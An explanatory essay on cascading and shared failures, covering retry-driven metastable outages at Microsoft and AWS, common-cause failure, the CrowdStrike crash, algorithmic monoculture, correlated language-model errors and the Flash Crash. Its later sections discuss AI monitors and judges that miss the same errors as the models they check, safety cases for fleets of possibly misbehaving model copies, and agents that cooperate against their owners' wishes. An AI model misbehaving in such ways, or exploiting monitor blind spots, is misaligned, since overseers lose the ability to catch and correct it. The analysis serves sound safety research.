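*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) defines a metastable failure as an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. In an ordinary overload, the system recovers once the shock is over (Haeberlen, *Modeling Metastability*, 2025). Drawing on a decade of experience with very large computer systems, Bronson and colleagues found that metastable failures had caused outages lasting from minutes to hours at large internet companies, even where there was no broken hardware, wrong setting or software bug. The root cause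 was often a feature that made the system more efficient or more reliable.

### Four copies of every request

Retrying is one of these features. A program that gets no answer to a request within a set time usually sends the request again. If 1 percent of requests go missing at random, allowing up to four attempts reduces the failure rate to 1 in 100 million and adds only about 1 percent to the load.

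Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. If a program using the service gets no answer within two seconds, it sends the request again, up to four times in total. A fault then freezes the servers for ten seconds while requests keep joining the queue. When the servers resume, the queue holds 22,400 copies of 8,000 requests.

The queue now holds more than 22 seconds of work, so a new request times out long before the servers reach it. The program resends it three times. The servers can't recognize abandoned copies, so they process them all. Original demand is still 800 requests a second, but each request now arrives four times, so the load is 3,200 a second. The servers finish 1,000 copies a second, nearly all of them too late, and the queue grows by 2,200 a second even though nothing is broken any more.

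Without retries, the servers would have used their spare capacity of 200 a second to clear the 8,000 waiting requests in 40 seconds. A freeze of one second would have been harmless even with retries, because no request would have waited long enough to time out.

The overload ends only if original demand falls below 250 requests a second, because four copies of each would then fill the capacity of 1,000. At 240, the queue would shrink by only 40 copies a second, so a queue of 22,400 would take more than eight minutes to become short enough for new requests to succeed. The owner could also add servers, but would need a capacity of more than 3,200 to handle demand that 1,000 had handled comfortably.

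| Original demand per second | If the service is healthy | If every request is timing out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 250 | Stays healthy | Recovers |
| 250 to 1,000 | Stays healthy | Stays overloaded |
| Above 1,000 | Becomes overloaded | Stays overloaded |

The rows of the table show the service in different conditions. Below 250, the service is stable, which The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* explains as recovering without help after any disruption. Between 250 and 1,000, it works normally but is vulnerable, because a large enough trigger can push it into the failed state, where it stays. Above 1,000, it is too small for its traffic.

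Like the three servers at 70 units, a vulnerable service shows no symptoms. At 800 requests a second, users get every answer on time, whether the programs are set to retry three times or not at all. Staying out of the vulnerable range would mean leaving three quarters of the capacity idle, so an owner has good financial reasons to accept the risk. If demand drops below 250 requests a second every night, an outage that starts in the afternoon will end by itself before morning, but demand on a service with customers all over the world may never drop that low.

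### Evidence from real outages

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from organizations of all sizes, including the largest cloud companies, and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They considered two kinds of trigger, jumps in load and drops in capacity.

In their own illustration of a retry storm, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Other activity on the same machines temporarily cuts its capacity to 600, requests start to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. The service therefore stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000. The increase is much smaller than the fourfold one in the earlier example, but doubling the load is enough to keep any service overloaded if it was running above 50 percent of capacity, and this one was running at 70 percent.

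Retries sustain an overload by adding work. An overload can also sustain itself by reducing capacity, as in Google's example of the service whose servers kept crashing. According to Huang and colleagues, engineers had been diagnosing such failures case by case, under names like "persistent congestion" and "death spirals", which may have hidden how much the failures had in common.

Of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, Huang and colleagues counted 4 as metastable. That count is better evidence of how common metastable failures are than the 22 cases, which they found by looking for such failures. With so few outages, the long-run share could plausibly be anything from about 8 to 55 percent, but even 8 percent is too high to dismiss. Small metastable failures are probably missing from the evidence, since companies seldom publish a report on an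 overload that someone ended in ten minutes.

The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) admired the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, saying that people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. If he is right, that strengthens the case for calling large metastable outages gray swans, because engineers could have learned about this kind of failure from several fields.

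### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar service, lost access to their mailboxes. The cause was a defect in a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July on its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to services such as Exchange Online and Teams. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the product, wrote that the company had introduced the fix over several weeks and that it then ran worldwide without trouble, for more than three months in all (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

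The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one software task at a time use a shared resource. Under some loads, tasks on the gateway servers queued for a lock faster than earlier tasks released it, and the waiting tasks used up processor time and memory until the servers stopped responding.

At 01:07 UTC on November 12, a network routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out, and an automatic system moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that services can switch between them. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions during this period, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. The main outage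 started 15 hours later.

Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was also out of service, which by itself gave each remaining server about 16 percent more work. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, in its preliminary report. In the final report, according to IBTimes UK, it described the reduction as part of routine operations while it installed a new version of the service. Microsoft said the reduction alone would have done no harm.

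Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes the combination of Teams traffic, reduced capacity and peak demand as normally within operating limits, but the defect had in effect lowered those limits without anyone knowing.

Conditions that are harmless separately can reach a hidden limit together, as in this invented example. Suppose the gateway servers are 60 percent busy at peak and 50 percent busy at other times, Teams adds a fifth to their load, and the defect stops any server that is more than 80 percent busy. At peak, the Teams traffic alone brings the servers to 72 percent, and the missing capacity alone brings them to about 70. Outside peak hours, the two together also bring them to about 70. The servers reach 84 percent only when both occur at peak, and without the defect they would have handled that load.

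The outage began at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to the remaining servers, which made those more likely to fail. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

Early accounts could be read as meaning 80 percent worldwide, because Lamanna wrote of the company's "fleet" without naming a region. IBTimes UK and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) both report that the final report's figure is for North America, which seems the better reading because it is later and more specific. If North America had half of the gateway servers, for example, the worldwide figure would be 40 percent plus whatever failed elsewhere.

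Microsoft divides its gateway into thousands of units of capacity, and barriers between units and between regions should have contained the failure. Lamanna wrote that they did not because of "a separate issue", which he did not explain, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes. When North America ran out of working servers on November 12, its traffic moved to other continents and carried the overload to places that the North American peak would not otherwise have affected. Sending users elsewhere works well when only a few servers are lost.

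IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage caused problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain it affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services, some of which canceled operations or went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, an outside consulting firm, estimated the losses at about $7 billion, though such totals depend heavily on how much of the delayed work people made up later.

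### Why testing missed the defect

Microsoft had tested the gateway under heavy load, but with different traffic and mostly on weaker machines. Lamanna explained that the contention was worse on newer hardware with more cores, the parts of a processor that work in parallel.

A more powerful machine can fail before a weaker one. Suppose each new connection holds the lock for a thousandth of a second, so that a server can admit at most 1,000 connections a second however many cores it has. An old machine with 16 cores, each able to prepare 50 connections a second, can prepare only 800 and never reaches the lock's limit. A new machine with 64 such cores can prepare 3,200, and the excess connections have to wait for the lock. Load tests on the old machine would not have revealed the defect, however heavy the load.

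Installing the update on a few servers first did not reveal the defect either. This method is good at catching defects that do damage soon, but this one had no effect until several conditions coincided. The months without a failure after July were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, 100 days without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent a day, and days without the combination of extra Teams traffic, missing capacity and a high peak hardly tested for the defect.

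IBTimes UK describes a memo in which Amanda Silver, another Microsoft executive, wrote that Lamanna said the component had gone through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. These sound like the near-accidents that Cook described. Lamanna was talking about the component's long history, so those failures can't have been warnings of a defect introduced in July, but they might have shown how the component behaved when several servers stopped at once.

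*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find vulnerable states before an outage. An engineer combines mathematical models of queues with simulations and imitation services, and refines them until they predict the conditions under which the real service could get stuck. Such a model could probably have shown that Microsoft's gateway would have trouble recovering from the loss of most of its servers, but it could not have included the lock, because nobody knew that the lock was a problem. Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem.

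### Almost a day to recover

Engineers first had to find out why the load was so high. Traffic to a server doubles if the number of users doubles or if half of the servers are missing. Microsoft did not establish that missing servers were the cause until about 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began. Silver compared the response to a "fog of war". Diagnostic data was spread across several systems, and engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats.

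Restarting the servers was not enough, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned and they stopped responding again. CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* draws on measurements by Kentik, a company that monitors internet traffic, and reports that repeated connection attempts by users' programs complicated the recovery. This independently supports Microsoft's account and suggests that retries played a similar role to the one in the invented example.

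Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change also worked too slowly, because the defect was months old. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. Installing it meant taking each server out of service, restarting it, applying the update, restarting it again, and returning it to the pool. They did this for large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. Working in large blocks probably also protected the returning servers from what happened to the server that restarted alone in the three-server example.

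Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to the other gateway system and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not switch. The first repairs took effect on part of the capacity at 07:20 UTC on November 13, and Microsoft dates the end of the disruption to 16:10, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Some customers waited less, including Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 and started to receive email again after nearly 18 hours (Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

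Retries also helped during the outage. Exchange Online normally retries delivery of a message for 24 hours, and Microsoft extended this to 48. The company said every queued business message eventually arrived, although some messages to long-unused consumer mailboxes expired. A mail server that retries occasionally over two days adds little load at any moment, unlike millions of programs reconnecting within seconds, which can keep a service down.

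Whether the outage was a metastable failure depends partly on the definition. The waiting traffic kept knocking out servers after Teams had moved away and the North American peak had passed, which is how a metastable failure behaves. However, the defect, which was part of the cause, was still there. The best argument for calling the outage metastable is that the same defective code had run for months under ordinary conditions. If engineers had restarted all the servers at once and kept most of the traffic away, the old code might well have worked again, but Microsoft had good reason not to risk it.

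### Amazon, October 2025

An outage at AWS a year earlier is a clearer example. On the night of October 19, 2025, US Pacific time, two copies of an automated program in the company's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and emptied the internet address record of DynamoDB, a widely used database. Other programs could no longer find the database. Engineers removed the trigger by restoring the record just over two and a half hours later.

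EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover when the DynamoDB database did. According to Amazon, EC2's control software has to keep renewing a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had lapsed while the database was out of reach. When it came back, the control software tried to renew them all at once. In what Amazon called congestive collapse, there were so many attempts that they timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

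The database worked and the control software had no new defect, yet the queue made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the control software, and the leases recovered about three hours after the database did. Customers could not start new virtual servers normally until early afternoon, roughly eleven hours after the original fault was repaired.

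At both companies, the backlog was more than the recovering system could handle. Amazon's software was sound, so its engineers could clear the backlog by holding work back and restarting machines. Microsoft's engineers also had to replace the code on every affected server. Neither Amazon's procedures nor Microsoft's automated recovery had been designed for a failure on that scale.

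## Shared components and shared errors

In a common-cause failure, a shared defect can stop many machines at once, without any of them affecting the others. Microsoft's gateway servers all had the same defect, but they failed one after another because each failure sent more users to the remaining servers.

### When a tenth of failures are shared

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to include common causes in their estimates of failure. Suppose a reactor has three emergency cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each pump fails to start on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail together on 0.01³ of demands, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops all three, such as a design defect or a mistake a technician made on every pump. These shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, so the reactor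 loses all its pumps about once in a thousand demands.

The share of failures common to all units is the beta factor, β. For *n* units that each fail with probability *p*,

P(all fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

In the example, the second term is less than one in a million, so shared causes account for more than 99.9 percent of the risk. A fourth pump would shrink only the second term and leave the risk at about one in a thousand. Reducing β from 10 percent to 1 percent would make the loss of all the pumps about ten times rarer.

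The beta factor model is the most basic model of common-cause failure, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a PTC help page for engineering software. It assumes that a common cause always disables every unit, so it can't represent a defect that stops two pumps out of three. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk models for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed methods. These methods estimate separately how often two units fail together, how often three do, and so on.

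β is hard to estimate from experience. In 1,000 demands, the three pumps would fail about 30 times in total, mostly one at a time, and there is a 37 percent chance that they would never all fail together. An engineer with that record would know fairly well how often a single pump fails but would have almost no evidence about shared causes.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent an update to certain Windows computers, and they crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the software on each computer supplied 20 inputs to the component that interpreted the update, but the update called for a 21st. The component read past the end of the list, into memory it should not have accessed, and this crashed Windows.

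CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) recounts that the company released the feature in February and that earlier updates to it worked as expected. Those updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the component never had to read it. CrowdStrike also had a program that checked updates before release, but it was built on the same wrong assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so it could not catch the mistake. No test covered an update that required a particular value in the last field.

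Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was broad despite this small share because many organizations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. Even organizations with separate staff, buildings and spare computers could lose their machines at the same time.

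Suppose a city has three hospitals, and each loses its computers on one day in 1,000. If the outages are independent, all three lose them on the same day once in a billion days. If a tenth of each hospital's outages come from a supplier failure that affects all three, they go down together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. No hospital could discover this from its own records, because a shared outage looks the same there as any other.

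The outage was a gray swan for most customers. Faulty updates were a familiar problem, but nobody could have predicted when one would crash millions of computers at once.

### When everyone uses the better algorithm

People and organizations that use the same method to make decisions can make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies this with a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

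For example, suppose there are three candidates, of whom only one is any good. A firm's own evaluators rank the good candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm does better, with 70, 15 and 15 percent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
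| Firm uses its own evaluators | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44 percent when neither does. The chance is higher without the algorithm because one firm's evaluators can make up for the other's mistake. If the firm that hires first misses the good candidate, the second firm still has a 70 percent chance of ranking that person above the remaining weak candidate. When both firms use the algorithm's list, the second firm hires the next person on it, so a good candidate ranked last gets no job.

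Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators has this effect, however accurate the evaluators are. They stress that ordinary errors are enough to cause it, without any unusual shock. But the proof shows only that such an algorithm exists, and a much better one would do no harm. In the example, the loss disappears if the algorithm ranks the good candidate last less than 12 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a somewhat different kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

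### Lenders with the same model

Shocks matter more in finance. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' converging methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Sellers of mortgage insurance such as AIG made a shared error of this kind before 2008, when they believed that house prices could not fall in many US states at once.

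Banks that use the same model are more likely to get into trouble together, even if sharing it makes no single bank less safe. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 percent chance a year that their credit model turns out to be badly wrong. If the models are independent, three or more banks are in trouble at once about once in 8,800 years. If all ten use the same model, all ten are in trouble about once in a century. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases, but healthy banks can take over a single failing bank, and no healthy banks are left to do that when all ten fail.

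A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. If banks used different models from the same provider, or ran them in the same data center, the models might make different errors, but an outage at the provider or data center would still stop them all at once.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Using different models helps only if they err on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, Helm, had 71 language models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60 percent of the time on Helm, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the average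 was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent.

Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

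Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

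An observed agreement of 91 percent would give these two models a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favors and the probability it assigns to its answers. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

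More accurate models may make similar errors because the questions they still get wrong are mostly hard or misleading. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against this explanation. Mistakes in the answer key could also make models look alike, because two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error when the key marks it wrong. This would affect accurate models more, since a larger share of their apparent errors would come from the key.

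The errors of newer models have not become more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The errors of five smaller models, each right about two thirds of the time, had a correlation of only 0.20. Randomly changing up to 10 percent of the reference labels barely affected the correlation among the smaller models. This result is less reassuring for the stronger models, because even a 3 percent error rate in the labels could explain a large part of their 8 percent of apparent mistakes.

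The size of the correlation depends on the task and how researchers measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. A surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. For people, though, the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to a few extreme questions.

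However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. A developer who needs two independent models would therefore have to measure their correlation on the intended task, because buying them from different companies does not guarantee independence.

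### How much agreement is worth

Developers often ask several models the same question and trust an answer more if most of them agree. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence such a group provides:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

Ten judges, made from five small models with two different prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three stronger models had a correlation of 0.56 and are equivalent to about 1.4. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

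A majority vote of the three strong models was right 93 percent of the time, barely better than a single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, the vote was right 68 percent of the time, below the individual models' average of 71 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

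Correlations between pairs of models can also hide the risk that every model fails on the same question. Suppose a question belongs to one of four equally likely types. On the first type, models A, B and C all fail, and on the other three types only A, only B or only C fails. Each model fails half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as if the failures were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions, when independence would predict an eighth. Suppose instead that no model fails on the first type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. The failure rates for single models and pairs stay the same, but all three models never fail together.

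Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such joint failures among 67 language models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2 percent, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pair of them predicted 2.3 percent. Chen explains the difference by supposing that every model gets a few questions wrong and that errors on the rest are independent, as in the beta-factor model. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. Some of the questions may also be faulty.

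The format of a test can also hide joint failures. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions. When the models could choose from a list of answers, at least one got each question right. Without the list, they all failed the same 10. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will probably guess right. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both used multiple-choice leaderboards, which may miss gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

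### When one AI system checks another

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work because human review is too slow or too expensive. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions between two options and gets 80 wrong, and a second model with the same error rate checks them. If their errors were independent, the checker would approve about 6 of the 80 mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it would approve about 48. A company that assumed independence would expect an error rate of 0.6 percent after checking, but the actual rate would be 4.8 percent.

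Kim and colleagues found this effect when they graded models with another model's answers in place of the correct ones. The grader scored models less accurate than itself too high, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones, and it scored more accurate models too low. Goel and colleagues tested 9 judges on 39 other models and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. They acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

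Shared errors also affect arguments that a large collection of AI systems is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could make such an argument by dividing the collection into subsystems, such as an AI agent and the program that monitors it, and arguing that each is unlikely to cause a catastrophe alone. The developer then has to show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

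One argument for the safety of a collection of AI systems is that it is fault-tolerant, meaning that it stays safe as long as only a few subsystems fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, and the safeguards can handle ten at a time. If the copies fail independently, more than ten misbehave on about 1 day in 100 million. If a tenth of the failures come from causes that affect every copy, more than ten misbehave on about 1 day in 10,000, even if the copies do not influence one another. The risk over a month is then about 0.3 percent. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe for a whole period of use.

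Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. A fleet of vehicles running the same software version has the same problem. Clymer and colleagues expect that people will eventually have to rely on AI advisors to judge whether very powerful systems are safe. If more capable models make more of the same mistakes, the advisors are most likely to miss the same dangers as the systems they assess.

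### The case for sharing

A shared component may still be the better choice. A supplier with thousands of customers can afford more testing than any one of them, and it hears about defects from all of them. Suppose the three hospitals could each write their own software, which would fail on one day in 1,000, or share a better program that fails on one day in 10,000. Over 27 years, separate programs would cause about 30 hospital-days of outage, almost always at one hospital at a time. The shared program would cause three, all on the same day. Sharing is better unless that one day does more harm than 30 separate outages, which it might if patients have nowhere else to go.

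A shared failure can also be quicker to diagnose, because one explanation applies to everyone. CrowdStrike's customers all had the same fault and could use the same workaround, although staff often had to apply it to each computer by hand, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days after the crash. Thousands of organizations with different faults might have taken longer to recover, but nobody can compare the two directly. Repairing so many computers at once also strains technicians more than the same repairs spread over years.

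In hiring, sharing affects firms and applicants differently. Kim and colleagues simulated a labor market in which language models ranked real résumés. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on the same randomly chosen model. But applicants who found jobs were happiest in that market, because those the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose.

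In a version where 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews even when the firms chose their models at random. If each firm had ranked applicants by lottery, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of those who got no interviews may have been unsuited to the job.

Combining different models can reduce accuracy if some are weaker than others. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On harder questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 3 points.

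A weaker model could instead have no vote and only raise objections for a person to review. In the example of 1,000 decisions, 48 mistakes got past both strong models. The small models in Hossain and colleagues' test shared few errors with the strong ones, so a small model might catch about half of the 48. But it would also object to about 300 correct decisions, and someone would have to review every objection.

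## Automated agents that react to one another

Banks that share a credit model can get into trouble together without dealing with one another. Automated decision-makers can also cause a cascade by reacting to one another, when each program's output is another program's input. The loop between them can cause harm even if every program does what its owner intended and no part breaks or exceeds its capacity.

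### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 percent for the day fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), identified one large sell order as the trigger.

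An investor wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule limited the program to a small share of the trading, but it used volume as a measure of demand, and volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly.

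High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. The resales added to trading volume, which made the sell program sell faster. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program starts by selling 900. If each contract it sells changes hands only once, its sales level off at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands five times, its sales level off at about 1,640. If each changes hands 12 times, its sales keep growing, because every 100 contracts it sells in one minute add 108 to the next minute's sales, which means λ in the branching model would be above 1.

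The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to the regulators' report, excerpted in Mother Jones (2010). In that time, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts in total, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. The other 30,000 went to short-term traders, who did not want to keep them. The price fell by more than 5 percent in the last four and a half minutes of that period. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares.

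Resale peaked just before the end. In about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume was extremely high, but almost no one was buying to hold. If that pace had lasted a full minute, the 9 percent rule would have required about 20,000 sales in the next minute, up from an average of 2,700 a minute until then.

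At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, a long time for programs that react in milliseconds. During the pause, the programs had no new volume or price to react to, and other buyers had a moment to come in. The price then steadied and began to rise. The pause did not cover individual shares, where the regulators found a second shortage of buyers.

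### How much did the order matter?

Apart from the sell order's 35,000 contracts, sellers sold about 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 that investors bought. This doesn't show that the order was solely to blame, because everyone else would probably have traded different amounts without it. Some of the other sellers were probably reacting to the falling price, and some buyers must have stayed away because of it.

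The timing also makes it hard to blame the size of the order alone. The program finished within 20 minutes, so it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts after 2:45, at about twice its earlier rate, but the price rose during most of that time. The market could absorb the faster selling once enough traders were willing to hold what they bought.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined the exchange's records of individual E-Mini transactions for that day and the three days before. A 2014 version concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The 2017 version reports that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The paper therefore gives little support to the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or began trading erratically. A firm that tested its program on the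 previous three days would have seen the same pattern cause no harm.

Other analysts blamed currency movements, a hedge fund's large purchase of options, or bursts of quotes that slowed competitors' computers. The order still seems the most likely trigger, but it explains less about how the fall spread, which depended on the resales, the links between markets and the nervousness of investors who had already lost 4 percent that day.

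### Errors that later agents build on

AI agents are programs built on AI models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They can pass one another claims and instructions as well as numbers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, those with different goals may come into conflict, and some may cooperate when their owners don't want them to. A cascade can occur in any of these situations, and it matters whether the agents spread a false claim, an instruction or a way of behaving.

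False claims spread when agents use one another's output as a premise. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeating claims or storing them unchecked for later use makes this worse. For example, a research agent might report the wrong version number for a piece of software. A second agent then writes code for that version, and a third approves both the report and the code because they agree.

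Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of language-model agents and counted how many adopted it. An agent counted as having adopted the claim if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. They described the results with a model in which *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from any one agent it reads in a round, and *δ* is the chance that it drops the claim again. If an agent reads three others that all hold the claim, its chance of adopting it in that round is

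1 − (1 − *β*)³

The table gives the values that fit their experiments best:

| Layout | *β* | *δ* | Final share holding the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, with a hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layered, one stage after another | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links within stages | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Decentralized, with direct links | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Each message was least likely to persuade in the decentralized layout, but the claim still reached almost everyone because agents heard it from several others. With these values, a claim that starts with one agent in a group of four that all read one another would spread to an average of 52 percent of the group after one round, 76 percent after two and 89 percent after three.

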